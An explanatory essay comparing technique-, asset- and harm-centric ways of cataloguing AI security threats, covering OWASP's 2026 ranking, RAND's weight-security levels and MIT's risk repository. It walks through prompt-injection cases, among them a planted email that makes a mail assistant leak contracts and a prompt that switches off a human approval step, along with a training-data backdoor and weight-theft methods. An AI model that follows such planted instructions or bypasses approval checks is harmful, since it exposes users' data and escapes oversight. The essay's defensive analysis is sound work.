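Until 2026, OWASP ranked the risks to language model applications entirely by practitioners' judgment. For the new edition, it also collected records of 7,714 incidents. ReversingLabs, citing Steve Wilson, who founded the list, reports that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The project built classifiers to sort the records, and 6,639 of the records, or 86%, had enough detail to be sorted. Wilson said the project had enough data to weigh in its decision for the first time in three years.

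OWASP gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. It reasoned that the list is a consensus product and a single noisy year of data could wrongly override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. A one-quarter weight was enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the data differed widely, but not enough for imperfect data to rewrite the list.

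The practitioner vote and the incident data differed widely on two entries. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, while the incident data alone would have put it outside the top ten. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. Invicti calls this the widest gap in the list. Misinformation moved up two places, to seventh.

Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and it ranked high in both the vote and the data. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, said in OWASP's announcement that this was the risk on which expert judgment and the data agreed most clearly. Invicti says much the same, although elsewhere it calls sensitive information disclosure the only entry on which the two fully agree.

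If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, prompt injection, which was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the data, would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, if it came second in both, would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP must therefore have weighted something other than ranks, such as the share of votes and incidents, or made an adjustment for prompt injection. If it weighted shares, an entry with a big enough lead in the vote could stay first with hardly any incidents.

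### What the low count for prompt injection means

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Security teams fight prompt injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases, and the count understates the risk. Invicti goes further and says low counts mean the defenses are working.

This could be right, but the incident data cannot confirm it. The count would also be low if practitioners overrate prompt injection, perhaps because it is the best-known attack on language models and easy to demonstrate. To choose between these explanations, OWASP would need to know how often attackers try prompt injection and how often they succeed against companies with weak defenses. Those companies should suffer many successful injections if defenses explain the low count, but few if practitioners overrate the risk. Logs of blocked attempts would also help, but a database of published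 vulnerabilities doesn't contain them.

Even if neither explanation is true, the way people record incidents could produce a low count. A vulnerability database records flaws in products. If an outsider plants instructions in a message to one company's own assistant, the company may have no product flaw to report and good reason to keep quiet. A recorded case may also go under another heading. MITRE's *CWE-1427* includes a library that turns questions into database queries, where prompt injection let attackers run arbitrary code. A classifier that assigns one label per incident could reasonably label this one code execution instead of prompt injection.

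By mid-November 2026, CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in the vulnerability database of Luxembourg's incident response center, listed only 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427. The two most recent are marked "proof of concept" for exploitation, which means that someone has shown how to exploit the flaw but doesn't mean that an attacker has done so. Counting records like these as incidents would produce data that reflects what researchers find and report as well as what goes wrong in use.

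The opposite effect probably inflates the count for misinformation. A database of AI harms collects false answers with visible consequences, so including such a database would raise the count. OWASP offers a more substantive reason for the high count, that models' output now drives decisions and tool calls, so a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action. That seems true, and it is a good reason to take misinformation more seriously than in the days of simple chatbots. But OWASP largely accepted the data when it showed more misinformation than practitioners expected, and discounted the data when it showed less prompt injection than they expected. Both decisions may be correct, but they need some evidence besides the count.

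A simpler defense of the ranking is that voters can consider how bad the worst cases would be, while a count treats every incident alike. One planted message that causes a company to lose its files may matter more than a hundred wrong answers. That would justify ranking prompt injection above misinformation even if successful injections are rare. But the ranking would then be a judgment about severity, which the incident data did not measure.

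### Is prompt injection a weakness?

A developer fixes an ordinary vulnerability by finding and repairing the faulty code. A trained model often has no such code, because its behavior comes from its weights, and nobody knows which weights to change to make it ignore every malicious instruction. Wilson told ReversingLabs that when the list began, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into something like a search box. Developers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Wilson now considers prompt injection unavoidable. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo explained that instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel, and developers have no equivalent way to separate them.

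MITRE's CWE defines a weakness as a potentially insecure behavior, whether it results from design, code, configuration or data, so a flaw that a model learned in training can qualify. However, MITRE places CWE-1427 in the product that builds the prompt, not in the model, so some cases can be repaired.

One of MITRE's examples is a chatbot that explains the difference between two CWE entries. The user is supposed to type two identifiers, but an attacker can add an instruction to write a pirate poem about a parrot. Rejecting anything that isn't "CWE-" followed by a number fixes this completely, because the valid inputs have such a narrow format. The mail assistant can't use this fix, since a valid email can contain almost any text. MITRE rates the effectiveness of cleaning up user input as "High", which is fair for the identifiers but looks much too optimistic for mail.

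MITRE also separates the weakness from the attack. It calls "prompt injection" an "attack-oriented term" for modifying prompts, whether through CWE-1427 or other weaknesses. If the prompt came from a third party the product should not have trusted, as in indirect injection, MITRE says the root cause may be a different weakness. So the theft in the mail example may not belong under CWE-1427, even though nearly everyone would call it prompt injection.

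Individual products vary in the same way. GCVE has a record of a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that could let a crafted prompt get past the step where a human approves code before it runs. The recommended fix is to upgrade to version 0.8.5. Amazon presumably repaired the approval step, because upgrading the tools would not make the model harder to fool. By contrast, REMS, a monitoring product, has an assistant that reveals its hidden instructions when a user tells it to ignore its rules, and CIRCL's record of that flaw lists no repaired version.

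"Prompt injection" therefore refers to three things: an attack by an outsider, a weakness in a product, and the model's tendency to follow instructions in whatever it reads. The product's developer can repair the weakness, which may be carelessly built prompts or an approval step that a prompt can switch off. The model's tendency is closer to a permanent condition, at least for now. The model's developer can reduce it through training, but the company that builds an application usually buys its model from someone else and cannot change this tendency.

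According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 guide advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, told ReversingLabs that permissions determine what a fooled model may do, and that they can be deterministic even when the model is not. For example, an agent whose credentials open only one record cannot leak the whole database, whatever the attacker writes.

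Maccherone accepts the principle but expects companies to respond by adding approval steps and policy checks. He points out that an agent behaves a little differently on every run, so nobody can approve its behavior in advance, and he would rather focus on detecting and correcting failures quickly. This is a better argument against approval steps than against restricting permissions, because the company doesn't have to predict what the mail assistant will try to do if the assistant has no way to send a file.

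OWASP's reply keeps the vulnerability-centric approach workable by addressing one weakness through the fix for another. A developer could do most of the useful work on prompt injection, the top entry on the list, by fixing excessive agency, the third. The reply is weakest where the application needs the same access that an attacker wants. An assistant that must read mail from strangers, open confidential contracts and send them to clients can do a great deal of damage even with no surplus permissions, so its owner has to decide which files are worth that risk.

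## The case for organizing by asset

A company deciding which files are worth the risk is already thinking about assets. An asset-centric list starts with what the company must not lose, which it usually knows even when it doesn't know who will attack or which flaw they will use.

Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), who all work at Intel, make the fullest argument for organizing AI threats by asset in *Threat Modeling for AI*. They argue that attacks on AI multiply quickly, while the things worth attacking, such as training data, prompts and weights, stay much the same. A company can therefore work out what an attacker could do to each asset and reuse that analysis when a new attack appears.

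### Analyze the system once

With a list like ATLAS, a defender picks an attack, looks for vulnerabilities in the product that would allow each step of it, and then repeats the process for the next attack. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this top-down analysis. They propose starting instead with the vulnerabilities the company has already found and recording what each would let an attacker do to an asset.

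Organizing by asset also helps a company that buys its model from someone else. The company can't see the supplier's training systems, so it can't trace an attack through them. But it can write down an assumption about the model, such as that outsiders may have added material to the training data, and then treat that assumption like a known vulnerability. It can justify a milder assumption with records of where the model came from, the supplier's reputation, or the amount of outside research on the model.

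The method has eight types of asset:

| Asset type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The user's question, earlier conversation, retrieved documents, tool descriptions |
| Outputs | Generated text, error messages, requests to tools |
| Output details | Confidence scores, explanations |
| Datasets | Data for training, for validation or for retrieval |
| Model parameters | Weights, and the values a model computes as it runs |
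| Validation or monitoring criteria | Thresholds for data quality or performance |
| Validation or monitoring results | Accuracy figures, patterns of errors |
| Hyperparameters | Model architecture, learning rate, rules for selecting data |

Some assets are easy to overlook. For example, a report on the cases a model gets wrong is useful to anyone planning to attack the model.

Security teams conventionally describe damage to an asset as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues leave availability, where an attacker can withhold the asset, unchanged and split confidentiality and integrity into four capabilities each. The table lists these capabilities from strongest to weakest.

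| Reading the asset (confidentiality) | Writing to the asset (integrity) |
|---|---|
| Inspect: read all of it | Make arbitrary changes: alter any part |
| Partially inspect: read some of it | Make limited changes: alter some of it, or only in certain ways |
| Indirectly inspect: infer its properties from how the system behaves | Influence: affect it by way of something else |
| Monitor: see whether and how often the system uses it | Contribute: add to it without being able to read it |

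The last capability on the right matters most for AI. The outsider who emails the mail assistant can only add to its prompt, not read it or edit what is already there, but that is enough for a prompt injection. A defender who recorded only whether an attacker can affect the prompt's integrity would have to group this outsider with someone who could rewrite the whole prompt.

### How an attacker's reach spreads

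Two rules connect the assets. The first is that a capability over one component of an asset gives the attacker a weaker capability over the whole. Suppose a company builds a dataset from two sources and an attacker controls one of them. If staff inspect the data as they label it, the attacker can make only limited changes to that source, because staff would catch anything obvious. The attacker has no access to the other source, so their capability over the whole dataset is only to contribute to it.

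The second rule covers assets that depend on other assets. Someone who can change the training data can influence the model, and someone who can change an input can influence the output. An attacker can also use an asset to learn about the ones it depends on. A model memorizes some of its training data, so an attacker who studies its answers can indirectly inspect data the company never deployed.

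The paper works through a backdoor in an image classifier that screens advertisements for prohibited content. In one version, the attack goes like this:

| Step | Asset | Attacker's capability |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gets harmless ads with a faint pattern into the data that the company collects for retraining | Training data | Contribute |
| The company trains the classifier, which learns to treat the pattern as a sign of a harmless ad | Model parameters | Influence |
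| The attacker adds the pattern to a prohibited ad and submits it | Input | Make limited changes |
| The classifier approves the ad | Output | Influence |

Only the first and third steps are requirements, since the other two follow from them. An attacker who can't afford the advertising space therefore can't use the backdoor.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues reduce every attack to a set of minimum requirements like this and store the results in a knowledge base. They then compare these requirements with the capabilities an attacker could gain over the company's system. An attack is possible if every requirement has a matching capability that concerns the same asset and is at least as strong. An attacker who broke into the company's storage and could alter the training data would therefore also meet the requirement to contribute to it.

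The company should save work by reusing its analysis of who can access each asset. If a researcher publishes another attack that requires contributing to the training data, the company already knows that an attacker could do so. If the attack requires reading the weights and nobody outside can, the company can rule it out and record why. It can also choose a defense that doesn't fix the original flaw directly. For example, it could have a second model check the classifier's decisions instead of retraining the classifier.

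The matching is fairly crude, though. The published algorithm checks each requirement separately, so a defender still has to ask whether one attacker could meet them all. An employee who can alter the data and a stranger who can buy advertising would together satisfy the test for a backdoor, even if they have no connection to each other. The capabilities also don't specify amounts, so "contribute" covers poisoning one image in a billion as well as a tenth of the dataset, and only the second may be enough to change what the model learns.

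### The case study and the objection to ATLAS

The paper's main case study is Enterprise RAG, a system that looks up a company's documents and passes them to a language model along with the user's question. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divided it into four zones: enterprise data, data processing, the language model with its filters, and monitoring. They listed what an attacker might do in each zone and matched those actions with controls. For a jailbreak, the attacker would have to craft a query, get it past the filter and receive the unfiltered answer. They found strong protection around the documents and the database that stores them, but the filter looked vulnerable to sophisticated prompts, so they recommended concentrating on the filter.

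This is sensible, but it is weak evidence for the method. The case study describes attackers' capabilities mostly as "read", "write" and "execute" and barely uses the nine finer capabilities, so it doesn't show whether they help. Anyone who had read an entry on prompt injection would also have suspected the filter. Nobody analyzed the same system with ATLAS for comparison, and the paper has no figures on how much time reuse saves. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues built an engine to automate the matching but report no results from it.

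A second example, an agent that writes software in the Rust language, is more persuasive. The attacker publishes a malicious package under the same name as one of the company's private packages. A prompt then leads the agent to add that package to a project without specifying the private source, and the build tool downloads the public copy. The attack involves the project files, the build environment and the company's package settings, which different people may maintain. Even here, the paper lists "write access" to a project file as a requirement, although the attacker never has it. The finer vocabulary would have better described an attacker who influences an agent that has this access.

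The objection to ATLAS is partly that it leads to repeated work and partly that fewer people can do the analysis. Suppose a hardware engineer finds a fault that would let an attacker briefly change a model's weights while the model is running. With ATLAS, the engineer would need to know a lot about attacks on AI to judge whether the fault matters. With an asset-centric analysis, the engineer only has to record which asset the fault affects and how. The knowledge base then lists the attacks that become possible.

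But somebody has to fill the knowledge base and break each new attack down into its requirements. This work moves from every company to whoever maintains the shared collection, which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues were still building in 2025. They accept that the two approaches complement each other and suggest that ATLAS could add asset information to its entries. That seems right, because their method needs a good list of attacks and would make such a list easier to use.

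### Which assets get a row

*Threat Modeling for AI* is mostly a method, with a list of assets inside it. Zeltser and Yu, in *The AI Defense Matrix*, offer something closer to a finished list. Its eight rows are classes of asset, and its six columns are the functions in version 2.0 of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each of the 48 cells names a type of control or tool. These are the rows, with a shortened version of the Protect column:

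| Asset class | Protect |
|---|---|
| AI-workload platforms | Harden the platform; check models before loading them |
| AI orchestration tools | Harden system prompts; allow only approved plugins |
| AI-generated code | Scan code with tools that know AI's typical mistakes |
| AI gateways and routers | Filter outgoing traffic; restrict access to tools |
| AI model | Model firewalls; weight protection |
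| Training data | Access control |
| Runtime AI data | Defenses against prompt injection and memory poisoning |
| AI agent identities | Narrow permissions; short-lived credentials |

The other columns cover what a company does about an asset before, during and after an incident. For training data, a company would set a policy on where datasets come from, keep an inventory, control access and look for poisoning. If it found any, it would quarantine the dataset, restore a clean copy and retrain the model. Including recovery is a strength of the format, since many lists of attacks have much more on preventing an attack than on recovering from one. A team can also easily look for gaps by checking each cell in turn.

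Zeltser and Yu use two rules to decide what gets a row. The main rule is that defending the asset must require considerations, processes or tools specific to AI. An earlier version included graphics processors and software containers, but they failed this test because ordinary security covers them. They belong in the Cyber Defense Matrix, the general list this one accompanies. The second rule, for close cases, is that two kinds of asset share a row if the same team defends both with the same tools. A model that a company runs itself and one it rents from a supplier therefore share a row, although they are clearly different assets.

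The matrix's rows depend on how people defend things, and much less on what those things are worth. For example, an AI gateway is at least as much a control as an asset, and AI-generated code is listed largely because it can be faulty. This grouping is practical because a company can assign each row to a team, but the matrix isn't an inventory of what the company could lose. In the mail example, the confidential file has no row of its own. It counts as runtime AI data when the assistant retrieves it, and otherwise belongs in the general matrix with every other document.

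Zeltser and Yu place attackers' tactics from ATLAS in the grid's cells for Identify, Protect and Detect, and link individual techniques to the assets they affect most. Prompt injection appears under both orchestration tools and runtime AI data. Zeltser and Yu also link the rows to several other lists, though one of these mappings gives the same OWASP risk two different numbers.

### A list for one asset

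*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the non-profit research organization RAND (2024), covers only one asset, the weights of the most capable models. It is about stopping people from stealing, copying or mimicking them.

RAND focused on model weights partly because of what a thief would gain. Weights result from expensive computing, data and research. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs little more than the model's architecture and enough computing power to run the model, and can then use it without restrictions or monitoring.

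The other reason was that weights are easier to protect than a model's architecture or training data. They take up terabytes, and most people who use a model never need to read the full file. An engineer could memorize the architecture, and training data often comes from public sources, so the developer doesn't have exclusive control of it.

The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. They include running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, attacking suppliers, entering buildings, and bribing or extorting staff. Only one category is specific to AI. RAND drew the list from published work and interviews with 32 experts. It generally looked for evidence that someone had used a method in the real world, but made exceptions for some that experts considered likely or had seen used in secret.

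The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with up to $1,000 to a state operation with about a thousand specialists and up to $1 billion. Eight of the methods were probably feasible only for the top two classes. RAND used these estimates and further advice to define five security levels, each of which includes all the measures from the levels below it.

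| Level | Whom it should stop | An added measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs for sensitive assets |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Keep weights on servers and off laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Let staff use weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state attackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
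| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Store weights on a completely isolated network |

Here, the asset determines only the scope of the list. RAND was concerned with theft, so it left out poisoned training data and prompt injection that doesn't lead to code execution. Within that scope, the entries are attack methods. RAND considered organizing them with ATLAS and ATT&CK, but decided against it because its purpose was narrower and it wanted a list that people outside cybersecurity could follow.

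The threats to a longer list of assets also came from the attack literature. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, defines seven business assets, such as training data and model parameters, and seven system assets, such as the hardware that runs the model. To find threats to them, Karagjaur reviewed 45 sources on attacks, extracted 24 variants and listed them under the assets.

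Karagjaur also tested the result on one model, Mistral Small 3.1, and reported a completeness score of 0.93 out of 1. The score measures how well the seven system assets matched the parts of a real system, not whether any threats were missing. Six assets matched fully, which implies half a point for the seventh. In a second test, 78% of the applicable jailbreak prompts produced harmful output with no safety measure, and 70% did with an official one switched on. These figures help evaluate the safety measure, but they would have been the same under any method of organizing threats.

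RAND's levels have had more practical influence. In 2024 the report said that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national program to reach it. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described a task force that wanted to give US laboratories the option of level 5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the group has more than 50 participants, including data center operators, chip providers and decision-makers at AI laboratories. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

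The leading companies are still some way from that level. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites a December 4 *Financial Times* report that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, which would be roughly enough to stop criminals but not a capable state. An executive can understand this finding without knowing any of the 38 attack methods. It would be hard to describe a company's protection against "AI threats" in general as clearly.

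### Is there a line from assets to threats?

Shostack, who preferred to start threat models from a diagram of the software, has argued for years against starting from assets. His main objection is that "there's no direct line from assets to threats". A team that has listed its assets still needs another way to find out what could go wrong with them. At best, the team can use the list to decide what to look for in a model of its software, so it might as well have started with the model. Assets may later help the team decide which threats matter most, but he doesn't think this is a reason to start with them.

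Shostack, in *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, tests the idea on a retail bank. It ought to work well there, because money is obviously the asset and moves between accounts in only one place, the general ledger. But nearly every system the bank runs can reach the ledger, including the website that shows customers their balances and the systems that transfer money to other banks. Even programs that calculate tax, which might seem only to read the ledger, can often move money. So a team that lists everything that touches the money ends up with a model of the software. It also needs more people to build that model, because someone has to explain the business processes.

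Shostack has two further objections. One is that many people can't do the first step, which is to list the assets. Some of Microsoft's processes began that way when he worked there. In *The Trouble with Threat Modeling*, he gives the example of a graphics library. A security expert might be able to name the library's assets, but anyone else "will come to a screeching halt".

The word "asset" also has several meanings. Shostack's *Assets, Again* distinguishes things you want to protect, things attackers want, and stepping stones to something else. Defenders tend to list the first kind. After Russian hackers broke into US government networks through the software company SolarWinds, journalists speculated about nuclear secrets and vaccine data. In *The Asset Trap*, Shostack guessed that the most valuable target was the keys that mail servers use to sign outgoing messages, since a thief could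 use them to forge convincing emails from officials. He didn't know whether he was right, but he was fairly sure that few defenders had listed those keys as assets.

Gunnar Peterson, who reviewed Shostack's book on threat modeling, disagreed with its approach of starting with software. He thought this suited software companies but worked less well for banks, healthcare companies and supply chains, where people already think about accounts, confidential data and suppliers' access. Starting with these assets gets more of the organization involved and makes it easier to connect a threat to its effect on the business.

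Shostack conceded part of this, and his answer to the question in his title was that it depends who you are. A consultant who reports to senior managers may have to start from the money, because the managers don't know how their systems fit together. His book was mainly for people who build or run software, and he thought they should start with what they know best. He also agreed that assets are a good way to connect threats to business impact, although in his experience they come up only after someone has found a problem in the software.

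*Threat Modeling for AI* answers some of these objections. It supplies a list of asset types, so beginners don't have to come up with their own. The knowledge base provides the steps from an asset to a threat that Shostack said were missing, and stepping stones count as assets from the start. An encryption key, for instance, is an asset because it protects the data encrypted with it, although keys are not among the eight AI asset types. However, the method starts with vulnerabilities from the company's existing threat model, so it doesn't really replace a model of the software, which was Shostack's point.

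*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), a review of the field, lists four papers with methods that explicitly add assets to a diagram of how data moves through the software. In one approach, analysts mark prompts and pretrained models on the diagram, then look up threats to them in ATLAS and another catalogue. All four papers evaluated their methods only through case studies, so it is still unclear whether adding assets helps analysts find more threats than using the diagram alone.

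### Do weights escape the objection?

Shostack's bank is a hard case because almost everything touches the ledger. Far fewer people and systems need access to a model's weights, and a developer can reduce the number further by keeping all copies on a few servers, limiting who may use them, and giving everyone else an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted access limited to the low tens of people, though others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic.

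The large size of model weights also helps defenders. If a company capped the data leaving its weight servers at one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to get out, even if the thief had the whole connection. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such caps work in practice, and some expected them to interfere with legitimate use. Still, weight theft is one of the clearest cases for organizing by asset, because the defender has a specific event to prevent and can think of this control just by knowing what the asset is and how big it is.

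Still, people can't work out every attack just from knowing where the file is. That wouldn't lead anyone to think of a bribed contractor or a compromised supplier, and RAND needed experts and past attacks to compile its list.

A rival can also copy much of what makes a model valuable without touching the file, by training its own model on the original model's answers. This is called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US agencies accused AI companies in China of doing this to leading American models. RAND had already included distillation among its 38 methods. Isolating the server doesn't prevent it, because users still receive the model's answers, so the original developer has to monitor and limit queries instead. In effect, that developer has two assets, the file, which stays in one place, and the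 model's abilities, which others can copy from its answers.

RAND's next report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same approach to a more diffuse asset, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It lists 44 methods of attack, six of them new, such as getting a researcher to talk and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Some important ideas are short enough that they could leak through an overheard phone call. The same idea may also exist in code, in a document and in several people's memories, each exposed to different attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore built their security levels around attack methods instead of assigning controls to types of insight, and made dividing up knowledge among staff the central defense.

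Prompts and agent memory are harder still. Almost anything an agent reads can end up in its prompt, and some of it may stay in memory for later sessions. To list everything that touches the mail assistant's memory, the company would have to trace every message, document, tool and earlier answer that could add to it. As with Shostack's bank, the result would be a diagram of the assistant. The contents may also be worth nothing to a thief. A note such as "send contracts to this address" matters only because the assistant will act on it, so a team listing its valuables would probably leave it out. Zeltser and Yu considered a row for prompts but rejected it, putting users' prompts under runtime AI data and system prompts under orchestration tools. This suggests that even people who organize by asset don't see prompts as a single kind of asset.

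An asset heading for memory is more useful after an attack. If the planted message left a note in the assistant's memory, blocking the sender won't remove the note, and the assistant may send out more contracts next week. Someone has to find the note, delete it and restore a clean copy of the memory. A company that has listed memory as an asset is more likely to have a clean copy and to know who should restore it.

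## The case for organizing by harm

A company cleans up its assistant's memory to protect its clients from harm. People who organize threats by harm start with what could happen to those clients. Directors, customers and regulators care about damage, and most of them don't know or care which technique led to it.

Much of the harm AI systems cause involves no attacker. A chatbot can tell a patient to take the wrong dose, and a hiring program can mark down good applicants because of their sex, even when both run exactly as installed. An engineer might eventually find a weakness in each system, but the patient and the applicants are harmed whether or not that happens.

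People can also use AI to do harm without attacking an AI system. A fraudster who clones an executive's voice, for example, is using software that works properly. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, so it has no natural place for this fraud, while a harm-centric list does.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines other people's lists into a harm-centered one. The March 2026 version has 1,725 risks from 74 documents, most of which cover only part of the field. It groups the risks mainly into seven domains, which are divided into 24 subdomains.

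| Domain | Subdomains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | A system works less well for some groups |
| Privacy and security | 2 | A system leaks or infers personal information |
| Misinformation | 2 | A user acts on a false answer |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Fraud, scams and blackmail |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | People rely on a system too much |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Jobs disappear or get worse |
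| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | An AI pursues goals that conflict with human ones |

Slattery and colleagues also coded each risk by cause, choosing one answer to each of three questions. They coded a risk as "intended" if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal.

| Question | Answers, as shares of the coded risks |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | An AI system, 42%; humans, 38%; both together or unclear, 21% |
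| Is it intended? | Yes, 35%; no, 35%; the rest unclear |
| When does it happen? | After deployment, 62%; before, 13%; both or unclear, 25% |

If an outsider uses a planted message to steal the confidential file, a human has intentionally caused a loss of privacy after deployment. If the assistant sends the same file to the wrong client by mistake, the domain and timing are the same, but an AI system has caused the loss unintentionally. A company that looks under privacy will find both cases, which is an advantage over a list of techniques because the people named in the file are equally exposed in both.

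The equal shares of intended and unintended risks are weak evidence that much harm needs no attacker, because they are shares of entries in documents. A risk that forty documents mention can count forty times, however rarely it happens. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks are.

However, accidents may be a shrinking share of reported incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, found that fraud, scams and manipulation made up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share from systems that lacked capability or robustness fell. But most of the fraudsters are presumably using AI on their victims, so a list of attacks on AI systems would miss these incidents too.

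Not all of the domains are harms. One is named after the people responsible, and the subdomains include security vulnerabilities and governance failure, which are causes. Slattery and colleagues say the grouping covers both hazards and harms, and they allow a risk to belong to several domains. Cyberattacks are 4.2 and fraud is 4.3 in the paper, but the repository's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses them. Anyone who exchanges data should therefore use the names rather than the numbers.

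### Recording the harm in an incident

The repository covers what could go wrong, while the AI Incident Database collects reports of actual incidents. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University developed a framework for recording the harm in those reports. CSET's definition of AI harm requires an AI system, a harm, someone or something that suffered it, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behavior. The framework separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy. It can also record near misses.

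The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* use the second edition of CSET's framework, which also records the technologies involved and the circumstances of each incident. CSET has stopped applying the framework, after using it on nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* draws on CSET's work to distinguish ten types of harm and scores each from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Language models do the scoring, so the tracker can cover far more incidents than CSET's annotators did. The initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the total as 1,600 and warns that the sample is biased because people submit the reports voluntarily.

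Harm is easy to understand but hard to rate. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports of ten incidents and scored each incident on all ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed somewhat more on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, at 0.56. The sample was very small, and some of the reports were incomplete. Still, the reviewers had the same instructions and the same text, so two companies rating their own incidents would probably differ more.

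Several language models matched or exceeded the two experts' level of agreement on severity. But the experts' agreement was only fair, so this is weak evidence that automatic scoring is acceptable.

### Harm in law

Regulators need to decide which systems deserve strict rules, and potential for harm is an obvious criterion. The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and puts extra duties on high-risk ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the tracker places 3% of incidents in the prohibited level and 35% in the high-risk level.

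Lawyers can also use a list of risks to search the rules. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project with CSET that linked more than 1,000 governance documents to categories of risk, industry and actor. A company worried about discrimination could find the relevant documents under that heading, which would be difficult starting from a technique such as data poisoning.

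The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is narrower. It gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. For the most capable models, it names four systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect the public or society on a large scale:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, if a model makes them easier to develop or use;
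- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, if a model enables large or sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, in which a model helps distort the beliefs or behavior of many people or of important decision-makers.

A developer who signs the code also has to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

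These four are routes to mass harm rather than the harm itself. Stopping there is sensible because a developer can test whether a model gives useful help with a weapon but cannot test for the deaths that might follow. However, the threshold of scale excludes many smaller harms, so a company that used the code as its only threat list would find nothing about a mail assistant that leaks one client's contract.

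### Turning threats into money

Companies often measure harm in money, and two recent attempts to do this for AI threats started from existing security lists. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, describes a language barrier between engineers, who talk about techniques, and directors and lawyers, who want to know how much a failure could cost and how much money to keep in reserve.

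Huwyler's taxonomy groups 53 sub-threats into nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial inputs, biases, unreliable outputs, drift (a model getting worse as the world changes), supply chain, and theft of intellectual property. Huwyler links each domain to losses of five kinds: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal, and reputation. A privacy failure, for instance, leads mainly to a loss of confidentiality and to legal costs such as fines.

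To work out how much money to set aside, a company turns a sub-threat into a specific scenario and estimates how often it will happen and what it will cost. It then simulates many possible years on a computer and chooses an amount that would cover the losses in, say, 95% of them.

Suppose the mail assistant leaks a file once every five years on average, and each leak costs $500,000. The average loss is $100,000 a year. If the leaks are independent, about 82% of years have none and about 98% have at most one, so a reserve that covers losses in at least 95% of years must be $500,000. Suppose a control then cuts the rate to one leak every 25 years. About 96% of years have no leak, so the reserve needed to meet the same 95% target falls to zero, although a leak would still cost $500,000.

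The answer therefore depends heavily on the estimated rate, the number companies are least likely to know. Huwyler acknowledges that vulnerability databases do not track how often models hallucinate or show bias, and suggests using expert estimates along with past data.

Huwyler tested the domains on 133 incidents reported between May 30 and November 17, 2025. Every incident fit a domain, with 61% under misuse and 27% under unreliable outputs. This is weak evidence for the taxonomy, because a category as broad as misuse can hold many kinds of incident. The test also didn't cover any of the financial estimates. Most of the domains are causes, and harm is only a second attribute, so the taxonomy is closer to a translation of security terms into business terms than to a list organized by harm.

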